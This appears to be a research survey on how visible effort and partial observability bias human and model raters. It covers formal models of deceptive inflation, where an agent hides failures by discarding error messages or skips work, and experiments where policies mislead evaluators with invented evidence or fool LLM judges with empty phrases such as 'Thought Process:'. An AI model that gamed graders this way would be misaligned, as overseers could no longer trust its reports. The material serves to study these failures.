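Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the 11,699 answers between 16 March and 18 May 2026 that could have been replays, and 65 percent of them were replays. They first checked that the choice between a replay and a fresh answer was random. For the same model and prompt, replays were only 1.3 percent longer than fresh answers, and the two kinds went to similar visitors at similar times.

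Visitors chose between a replay and a fresh answer in 474 votes, and the replay won 22 percent of them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng estimate that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the week and for which two models were competing. The estimate uses 1,005 votes and excludes ties.

Votes were also recorded for 265 stored texts that were streamed to one visitor and shown all at once to another. On average, the same text won 57 percent of its votes when it streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once. The lottery did not decide which appearances to compare here, so different kinds of visitors could have seen the two versions. The lottery comparison avoids that problem, and the identical texts show that different wording can't explain its result.

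Visitors used the optional labels on their votes to criticise the content. Even when the texts were identical, they were 23.2 points less likely to call a replay complete, 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. Because visitors chose whether to add labels and did so along with the vote, they may have been justifying a preference they had already formed.

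Replays lost partly, but not only, because the answer beside them was visibly in progress. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6 percent of answers when both sides streamed. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower than that when the other answer streamed, and 1.4 points lower when both were replays.

The 25.8 points apply only to visitors who picked a winner, and most didn't. Without a replay, about 11 percent of all eligible answers won a vote and about 11 percent lost one. A replay lowered the share that won by 1.5 points and raised the share that lost by 2.3. The prompts were also unusually repetitive, because the platform could only replay an answer to a question that somebody had asked before. Ten prompts accounted for 62 percent of the answers, and many were short questions such as what the capital of France is. The effect may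 be different for long, unusual requests, where people have more to read and perhaps more reason to read it.

### Credit for effort or easier reading

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give two explanations for the penalty. People may mark down an answer that appears all at once because they think less work went into it. Or text that appears at a readable pace may be easier to follow, while readers skim a block that arrives all at once. A replay simultaneously changed the speed, the gradual display and the time people had to read along, so both explanations predict the same votes.

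Two other studies give some support to the reading explanation. Jin and Gong found in 2026 that people accept AI text more readily when it appears word by word than line by line, because they feel more immersed in it. In a 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people rated the same text highest when it appeared slightly faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace they found most comfortable. However, the effect on quality ratings was small and seems unlikely to explain a swing from 57 to 29 percent.

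Very short answers should help separate the explanations, because readers take in a sentence at a glance however it arrives. For answers under 300 characters, the estimated penalty was 19.1 points, but with a standard error of 10.0 it could be close to zero or close to 40. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest a cleaner test, in which an experimenter shows everyone the same text on the same schedule and tells half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. This information should weaken the penalty if it comes from beliefs about effort, but make no difference if it comes from ease of reading.

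Whichever explanation is right, a chatbot could not have learned to exploit this effect in training, because the platform decides whether an answer streams, and a reward model that reads only the text gets the same input either way. These votes would make the reward model's training data noisier without teaching it to favour streaming. The experiment does show that people who believe they are judging an answer's substance can be responding to something else.

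A policy does, however, control how long its answers are. In the same data, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often. This shows how strongly votes can favour a feature that is easy to produce, but not that people reward padding, since longer answers may contain more useful material.

### When waiting counts as thinking

If people credit effort, they might also prefer answers that take longer. Comparing slow answers with fast ones isn't enough to test this, because slow answers tend to be long answers to hard questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and that amount of text. They used only the part of the delay that came from congestion, which they estimated from how slow the same model was for other visitors on the same day.

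Slower answers did not get more votes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of doubling the wait runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But doubling the wait made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23.1 percent. As on Buell and Norton's travel sites, people gave no extra credit for a longer wait once they could watch the work.

A pause before the answer starts may instead make the answer seem more thoughtful. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people each do three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker, with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word and then always wrote at the same speed. On a seven-point scale, people rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after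 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but that result is weaker because the researchers tested seven ratings, and one could easily have differed by chance. The length of the wait did not change ratings of trust or the way people used the assistant.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 63 said it made little or no difference. About 14 percent suspected a technical problem. People can therefore mistake a pause for deliberation, but the pause raised ratings by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and more than doubling it from 9 seconds added almost nothing.

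Slowness can also count against a machine. Efendić and colleagues found in 2020 that people judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate, and relied on them less, when it produced them slowly. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng's account of that work, people took delay as a sign of effort in algorithms and human forecasters alike, but gave the algorithm no credit for it because they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm. Bayesian models of effort can accommodate this, because in them what effort implies depends on how hard the task seems. People may expect even a machine to need thought to advise a friend on a career change, but not to calculate a forecast.

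### Reasoning that people can read

Many chatbots now show users some of the reasoning text they write before an answer, or a summary of it. This differs from streaming because training can shape what the model writes, and because the text may contain evidence that helps readers judge the answer. If people agree with the answer more often after reading the text, they may be crediting visible effort, or they may have checked the steps.

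In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each participant judged 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI recommendation. For the first 20, the participant and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also saw a rating of personality fit and knew that the AI had not. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, one saw a single line of reasoning, and one saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

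| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information for the participant | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy with the extra information | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even when they knew that it lacked an important fact. Their own knowledge also helped them less when they saw the reasoning. But part of that difference may come from the first 20 candidates. The AI did better than unaided participants on those, so agreeing with it more often modestly raised participants' accuracy and left less room for improvement.

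Showing three lines of argument instead of one made no detectable difference to how much people agreed, so they were not simply giving more credit for more visible work. Chen, Gao and Liang had the reasoning rewritten so that every line ended in the final recommendation, which made it tidier than a model's raw text. Readers might have been more sceptical of a version with false starts and doubts.

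### Do reasoning traces persuade without informing?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could partly follow but mostly couldn't solve. Each person saw eight problems with AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly.

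Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only DeepSeek R1's answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
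|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 53.8 to 60.4 percent, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3 to 41.9 percent. These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. If a trace only persuaded, people would also accept more wrong answers, and their accuracy would not change.

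The claim fits the one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of both right answers (by 13.6 points) and wrong answers (by 3.8 points), though accuracy still went up.

These differences are too uncertain to show that traces inform people. Each group made about 200 judgments. Even if all the judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way on the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, and about 14 points on the change in acceptance of wrong answers. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments. A trace could therefore be quite helpful, or it could make people noticeably more likely to accept wrong answers.

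Palod and colleagues also compare traces that participants found helpful with those they didn't. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they had accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time and judged correctly 55.8 percent of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they had accepted the answer 35.6 percent of the time and judged correctly 66.7 percent of the time. Participants judged the answer before they rated the trace, so accepting an answer may have made them more likely to call its trace helpful. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that convincing traces harm judgment.

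On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, and so were least able to check, accuracy was 46.7 percent with the answer alone and 58.9 percent with a trace, the highest of any group.

The general worry that explanations persuade people of wrong answers has better support elsewhere. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. To measure how much of the effect comes from visible effort, an experimenter would need to compare real traces with equally long text that sounds just as diligent but contains no evidence about the answer. A similar method can show whether reasoning phrases mislead model judges.

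### Explanations that argue both sides

Palod and colleagues recommend showing people arguments for and against an answer, which they compare to asking a peer reviewer for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. They say only this format led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than when people saw the answer alone. But in their figures, summaries of the trace also did both, by smaller amounts.

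Two-sided explanations and full traces led to exactly the same accuracy, but people who saw two-sided explanations accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw full traces.

Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, it was right half the time. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates seen there, but the AI was right nine times in ten, they would judge about 72 percent of its answers correctly with traces and 66 percent with two-sided explanations. With an AI that was right one time in ten, the figures would be about 49 and 55 percent. People would probably adjust to a better or worse AI, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. The two-sided format makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

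The arguments against an answer can be empty. The prompt always asked for reasons the answer might be wrong, even when it was right. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against it consisted mostly of mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether such a warning points to a real error, and may become more doubtful of everything.

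## What a formal model of partly informed raters predicts

Experiments on human judges show how people rate work they can't fully check. Lang and colleagues used a mathematical model to study what an AI system would learn from those ratings, which the experiments don't show. In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment but the rater sees only part of it, a condition called partial observability. The training method doesn't account for this difference and treats every choice the rater makes as a judgment of what really happened.

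### From the true return to the apparent return

Take an agent that installs software on a user's computer. One run of the agent is a sequence of states, *s*. It has a true return, *G(s)*, which is the total reward the rater would give it with full knowledge. The rater sees only what the run leaves in a log file, *o*. Different runs can leave the same log, so the rater has a belief, *B(s | o)*, about how likely it is that each run produced it. The rater values the log at the average return of those runs, weighted by the belief:

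$$\text{estimate}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

If a rater thinks a log has a 70 percent chance of coming from a run worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of coming from a run worth 0, the rater estimates the run's value as 7.

The rater chooses between two logs according to the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips of a robot, except that the rater's estimate for each log, multiplied by a number β, replaces the clip's reward. The higher β is, the more reliably the rater picks the log with the higher estimate. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational.

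A reward model trained on these choices can learn only the estimates. It gives each run the value of the log that the run leaves, called the apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. If the same run always leaves the same log and the rater makes unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent returns exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, although the rater wanted the one with the highest average true return, $J$. The hovering hand of OpenAI's robot had nearly the same apparent return as a real grasp, so the ratings did not favour the grasp.

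### Overestimates, underestimates and a theorem

A rater can be wrong about a run in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation and underestimation errors as

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

and write $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$ for their averages over the runs a policy produces. They then compare the policy that training favours with the policy that is truly best.

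The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if its $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the best policy's, meaning that it looks better to the rater and the rater overrates it by more. It shows overjustification if its $\bar{E}^{-}$ and $J$ are both lower than the best policy's, meaning that the rater underrates it by less but its work is worse.

Giving someone better information can be a failure if it takes time from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the details of last week's work, the advisor is better informed but can't help with the next step.

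The main theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same log, that the trained policy is not truly best, and that the truly best policy is not among those that look best to the rater. Under these assumptions, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

because the gap between appearance and truth is whatever the rater overestimates minus whatever the rater underestimates. The trained policy looks better than the best policy and is worse, so its gap is larger. That can happen only if it has more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

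The theorem sorts failures into types but gives no estimate of how often training fails. A rater's mistakes may do no harm if the best policy still looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training finds the best policy even though the rater overrates it, and another in which training finds an inferior policy that the rater underrates.

### What a silent log is worth

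A small example, modelled on one in the paper, shows when each failure occurs. An agent can install a program quietly, install it with verbose logging, or skip the installation. A quiet installation is worth 5, a verbose one is worth 4 because the rater dislikes reading the long log, and skipping is worth 0. Quiet installation and skipping both leave a silent log. When the rater sees a silent log, they believe with probability *p* that the agent installed the program.

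A silent log therefore appears to be worth 5*p*, while a verbose log appears to be worth 4, its true value. If *p* is below 0.8, training favours verbose logging. If *p* is above 0.8, quiet installation and skipping look equally good, and both look better than verbose logging, so training could produce either one. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because the best policy is among those that look best.

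The tie breaks once installation can fail. Suppose the installation succeeds with probability *q*, and a failure costs 1 point and always leaves an error message. Skipping never produces an error message, so it now looks strictly better than quiet installation. It also looks better than verbose logging when

$$5p > 4q - (1 - q), \quad \text{that is, when } p > q - 0.2$$

With a 90 percent chance of success, the three policies compare as follows:

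| Policy | True value | Apparent value if *p* = 0.5 | Apparent value if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Install with verbose logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Skip | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

When *p* is 0.5, training favours verbose logging. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 0.9 points of real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. When *p* is 0.9, training favours skipping. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater values a worthless run at 4.5. Skipping also meets the formal definition of overjustification, since the rater slightly underestimates quiet installation and never underestimates skipping. That second label is of little use here, because an agent that skips the work hasn't justified anything.

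Harder jobs make skipping more attractive. If the installation succeeds only half the time, it is still worth attempting, but skipping looks best once *p* is above 0.3. A rater can therefore reward the agent for doing nothing even while thinking that a silent log probably means it did nothing.

### Hidden failures and the cost of suspicion

In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. This time the log normally shows both successes and failures, but the agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed attempt to install CUDA.

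If stopping is worth 0, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, an open failure is worth −5 and, in the paper's test cases, a hidden failure is worth −6. A rater who sees no mention of CUDA and suspects a hidden failure with probability *h* values the run at −6*h*. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever *h* is below 5/6, or about 83 percent. With an even chance of success and *h* at 50 percent, the rater values the policy of hiding errors at 3.5, although it is worth only 2, and correctly values open installation at 2.5.

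More suspicion stops the agent from hiding errors, but it can also lead raters to penalise an agent that is right to stop. If the installation has only a 10 percent chance of success, trying it openly is worth −3.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But to a rater who suspects a hidden failure with probability 90 percent, stopping appears to be worth −5.4. Training then favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail. This is also overjustification, since the agent makes a visible effort to avoid looking as if it hid a failure.

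### Simulations and rater-aware training

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds in simulation. They built an artificial rater that followed their choice formula, fitted a reward model to its choice probabilities, and calculated the best policy for that reward model. They repeated this for a range of beliefs and penalties. In the CUDA example, the policy changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the other example, where the agent installs the Python library NumPy, there were four exceptions, in which the agent logged verbosely when it should have skipped the installation. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they involved no human raters or language models, so they are not evidence about how often either failure occurs in practice.

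They also tested a remedy, which is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater sees and believes. Standard training fits the reward model as if the rater had judged the run itself. Rater-aware training looks for true returns that would explain the rater's choices after averaging over the rater's beliefs. The two methods gave these results in four test cases:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief when the log is silent about the task | Standard training | Rater-aware training |
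|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of a success | Skips | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of a success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly |

Standard training produced an inferior policy in every case, while rater-aware training produced the best one in the last three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes, the CUDA case with a 10 percent chance, to luck, because under their theory the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

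### When perfect knowledge of the rater is not enough

The small installation example shows how information can be missing. Suppose the developer knows that *p* is 0.5 and learns from the rater's choices that a silent log looks as if it is worth 2.5. Then

$$0.5 \times G_{\text{quiet}} + 0.5 \times G_{\text{skip}} = 2.5$$

A quiet installation could be worth 5 and skipping 0, but values of 0 and 5, or 100 and −95, would fit the rater's choices equally well. More comparisons of the same logs don't help, because the rater would make the same choices whichever values were correct.

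Other runs with unambiguous logs sometimes make it possible to work out the missing values, because a run's return in the model is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. If those runs establish that skipping is worth 0, the equation gives 5 for quiet installation. In the NumPy example, the rater's choices determine every return up to a constant.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. The raters' choices therefore determine only an average of the returns for the two cases, and a learning algorithm could give an arbitrarily high reward to success with errors discarded. An agent trained on that reward would go on hiding failures, as it did in the first test case.

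Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and write it as

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The first part contains all changes to the returns that cancel out in the rater's estimates. The second contains all returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If a change belongs to both, no amount of feedback can rule it out. In one of the paper's examples, returns that fit the feedback perfectly lead to a policy even worse than the one standard training would choose.

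A developer would also have to know the rater's beliefs, which differ between people. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. How small the mistakes about beliefs must be depends on the case. In the installation example, suppose the developer knows that skipping is worth 0 and assumes that *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.9. The inferred value of a quiet installation is then about 5.6, and training still favours it. If the developer instead assumes 0.2 when *p* is really 0.1, the inferred value is 2.5, and training wrongly favours verbose logging.

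People also don't form a belief about every state a computer passes through, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about a few features that matter to them. They also mention combining a few full inspections, which take more effort, with many partial ones. The developer would then need to know less about the rater's beliefs.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model has a single rater. Lang and colleagues defend this when all raters follow the same written guidelines, but raters who agree on what good work is can still differ in how far they trust a silent log. Suppose half of them put *p* at 0.6 and half at 0.95, installation never fails, and β is 1. The first group picks the silent log over the verbose one 27 percent of the time and the second 68 percent. Overall, raters pick the silent log 47 percent of the time, so training narrowly favours verbose logging even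 though half the raters prefer the silent log.

The rater's beliefs also stay fixed while the policy changes. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the average true return and the problem would disappear. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always skips the installation would value its silent log at 0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

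Real raters learn something about the systems they rate, but probably late and imperfectly. In the installation example, raters who trust silence would first reward skipping. Once they found programs missing, *p* might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and a new round of training would favour verbose logging. That would raise the true value from 0 to 3.5, still short of 4.4. Training could keep favouring verbose logging, because raters who see only verbose logs cannot find out whether an agent that works quietly has become trustworthy.

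Lang and colleagues consider Boltzmann-rational choice an optimistic assumption and expect real problems to be at least as bad. One reason to agree is that their rater gives no credit for visible effort itself. The rater would rather not read verbose logs, and verbose logging wins in the model only because it shows whether the agent did the work. A rater who added 2 points for visible diligence would rate a verbose installation at 6, above a quiet one, even when certain that both had succeeded. The effort heuristic is a bias of this kind, so the model can explain displays of effort only when they give the rater information.

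In their model, Lang and colleagues also assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, and they set aside the case of an agent that tells the rater how its work went. If raters believe such reports even part of the time, an agent that skips the work has an easy way to look better. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, mention a real case in which AI auditors learned to report conclusions that they hadn't established.

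Finally, the theorem concerns the policy that looks best after unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation. Real training starts from a model with existing tendencies, stops long before that point, and can't reinforce a trick the model never uses. Explaining which behaviours become common during training requires a theory of the training process.

### How a display spreads during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow such a theory from evolutionary biology. They call any measurable property of a model's outputs a trait, and give each output a trait score *s*, such as 1 if a log is verbose and 0 if it isn't. A training update makes some outputs more likely and others less. If ω is an output's new probability divided by its old one, the average level of the trait, *T*, changes by

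$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. It has a second term for traits whose score changes during the update. That term is zero for any trait that can be measured from the output alone, because a verbose log is still verbose after the model is updated.

Suppose 40 percent of an agent's runs have verbose logs. If an update makes each of those runs 1.15 times as likely and every other run 0.9 times as likely, the covariance is 0.06 and the share of verbose logs rises to 46 percent.

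The equation applies whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward. For example, a grader might only test whether NumPy works and never read the log. Verbose logging will still spread if the agent's verbose runs happen to succeed more often, perhaps because they resemble the work of careful programmers in its training text. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking and demonstrate it with an artificial policy that has 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action has a hidden quality, which sets its chance of reward, and may also have a trait that doesn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when good actions tended to have it and rarer when bad ones did.

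A display can grow during training without having fooled a rater. The Price equation can't show whether it has, because the covariance is the same for a trait that causes success and one that merely accompanies it. Soubki and colleagues also stress that the equation accounts for changes after they happen and doesn't forecast them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

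Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training updates equally among 10 graders, each of which gives credit for a different display. A habit that pleases only one grader gains from 100 updates, while a strategy of working out what the current grader wants can gain from all 1,000. With 100 graders, each habit gains from only 10 updates. The general strategy may still lose if it is very rare at the start. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, roughly following a power law.

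Doing the task properly also works across graders, provided that they can recognise good work. A variety of graders should therefore favour working out what the grader wants over honest effort mainly where graders make mistakes that an agent can predict. Even then, an agent that seeks reward may behave well when it expects close inspection. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its program to pass the tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Experiments will have to show whether ordinary training produces such agents, and the early results differ between models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

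## Training experiments in which policies learn to please the grader

A policy's score can rise during training because its work is improving or because it is getting better at pleasing its grader. Experimenters can tell which only if they can check the work independently, so most experiments on this question use reading, mathematics or programming tasks whose correct answers the experimenters know.

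### Human evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve problems that had an average of 34 tests each.

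The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

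After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
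| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first version of the question task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. This looks like the deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' model, because approval rose along with the evaluators' tendency to overrate the work.

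After training, the question-answering model displayed competence by inventing more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model instead made its mistakes harder to find. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its error was easier to spot. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why they missed the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

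Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong outputs, so it still shows that people can miss misleading outputs, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce them.

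### Length, confidence and other biases of reward models

A reward model that learns from people's choices can also learn their biases. Wen and colleagues cite two studies from 2023: Hosking and colleagues found that people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, and Kabir and colleagues found that people did so because the answers were verbose. Votes on compar:IA also favoured longer answers.

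In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a model to write helpful answers, using a reward model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, the trained model learned to write lengthy answers of lower quality. Training with this grader led the model to add length for show, which made its answers worse.

Other researchers have deliberately built models that exploit such biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one that exploits systematic biases in reward models and conceals this objective. It replicates a model that four teams had investigated in an auditing exercise. In related work by Marks and colleagues, a model learned from documents what reward models prefer and then acted on it. These models show that a language model can learn to act on a description of its grader's biases. They are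 useful for testing detection methods, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such an objective.

### A policy that stopped answering

Model judges can have stranger weaknesses than favoring long answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding one when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions with known answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and replied YES or NO. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

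During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When tested on about 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94 percent of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these empty responses correct.

Such a phrase can take over because it can earn more reward on average than trying to answer. Suppose a policy answers half of its questions correctly and the judge always grades full answers correctly. Trying to answer then earns 0.5 on average, while an opening phrase that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time earns 0.9. Even if the judge accepted the phrase only 15 percent of the time, it would still earn more than trying on questions that the policy gets right less than 15 percent of the time.

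Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on other judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English phrases, and the word "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used five sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to science. None of the responses contained an answer, so every YES from a judge was a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the average over all ten responses and five sets. The judges date from 2024 and 2025.

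| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | Average, all responses and sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 24.4% | 21.1% | 53.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 23.1% | 14.7% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
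| o1 | 17.2% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 37.3% | 6.0% |

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as an answer to 57.7 percent of questions from MATH, a set of high-school problems, but to none in a set of questions from many subjects.

### Did the judge see effort or malfunction?

Several judges accepted a blank space about as often as "Let's solve this problem step by step", so they may not have been giving credit for apparent effort the way people sometimes do.

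Some judges favoured the phrases. Averaged over the five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted the three English phrases 28 percent of the time and the blank space and punctuation marks 10 percent. For o1, the figures were 12 and 4 percent. But Claude 4 Sonnet accepted both about equally often, and Llama 3 70B accepted the blank space and punctuation more often. The exact wording also mattered more than one would expect if judges were responding to signs of effort. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1 percent of the time but the Spanish "Respuesta" only 1.9 percent.

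Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges often solve the problem themselves, see that their own answer matches the reference, and reply YES without properly comparing the policy's response. They had occasionally noticed Claude 4 doing this. To test the idea, they gave the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on the arithmetic problems and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. An opening phrase sounds just as diligent without the question, so credit for apparent effort can't have been the main cause of the errors on these two sets. But on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, which the explanation doesn't account for.

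Asking the judges to reason before deciding did not reliably fix the problem. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate on the arithmetic problems rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent when it reasoned first and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts. With the same change, Llama 3 8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6 to 42.5 percent.

Signs of deliberation can still sway judges in other settings. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which reasoning models compared two answers. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the answers made the models notably more likely to prefer the second one, even though the phrase contained no information about either.

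### Repairing the judge with unfinished answers

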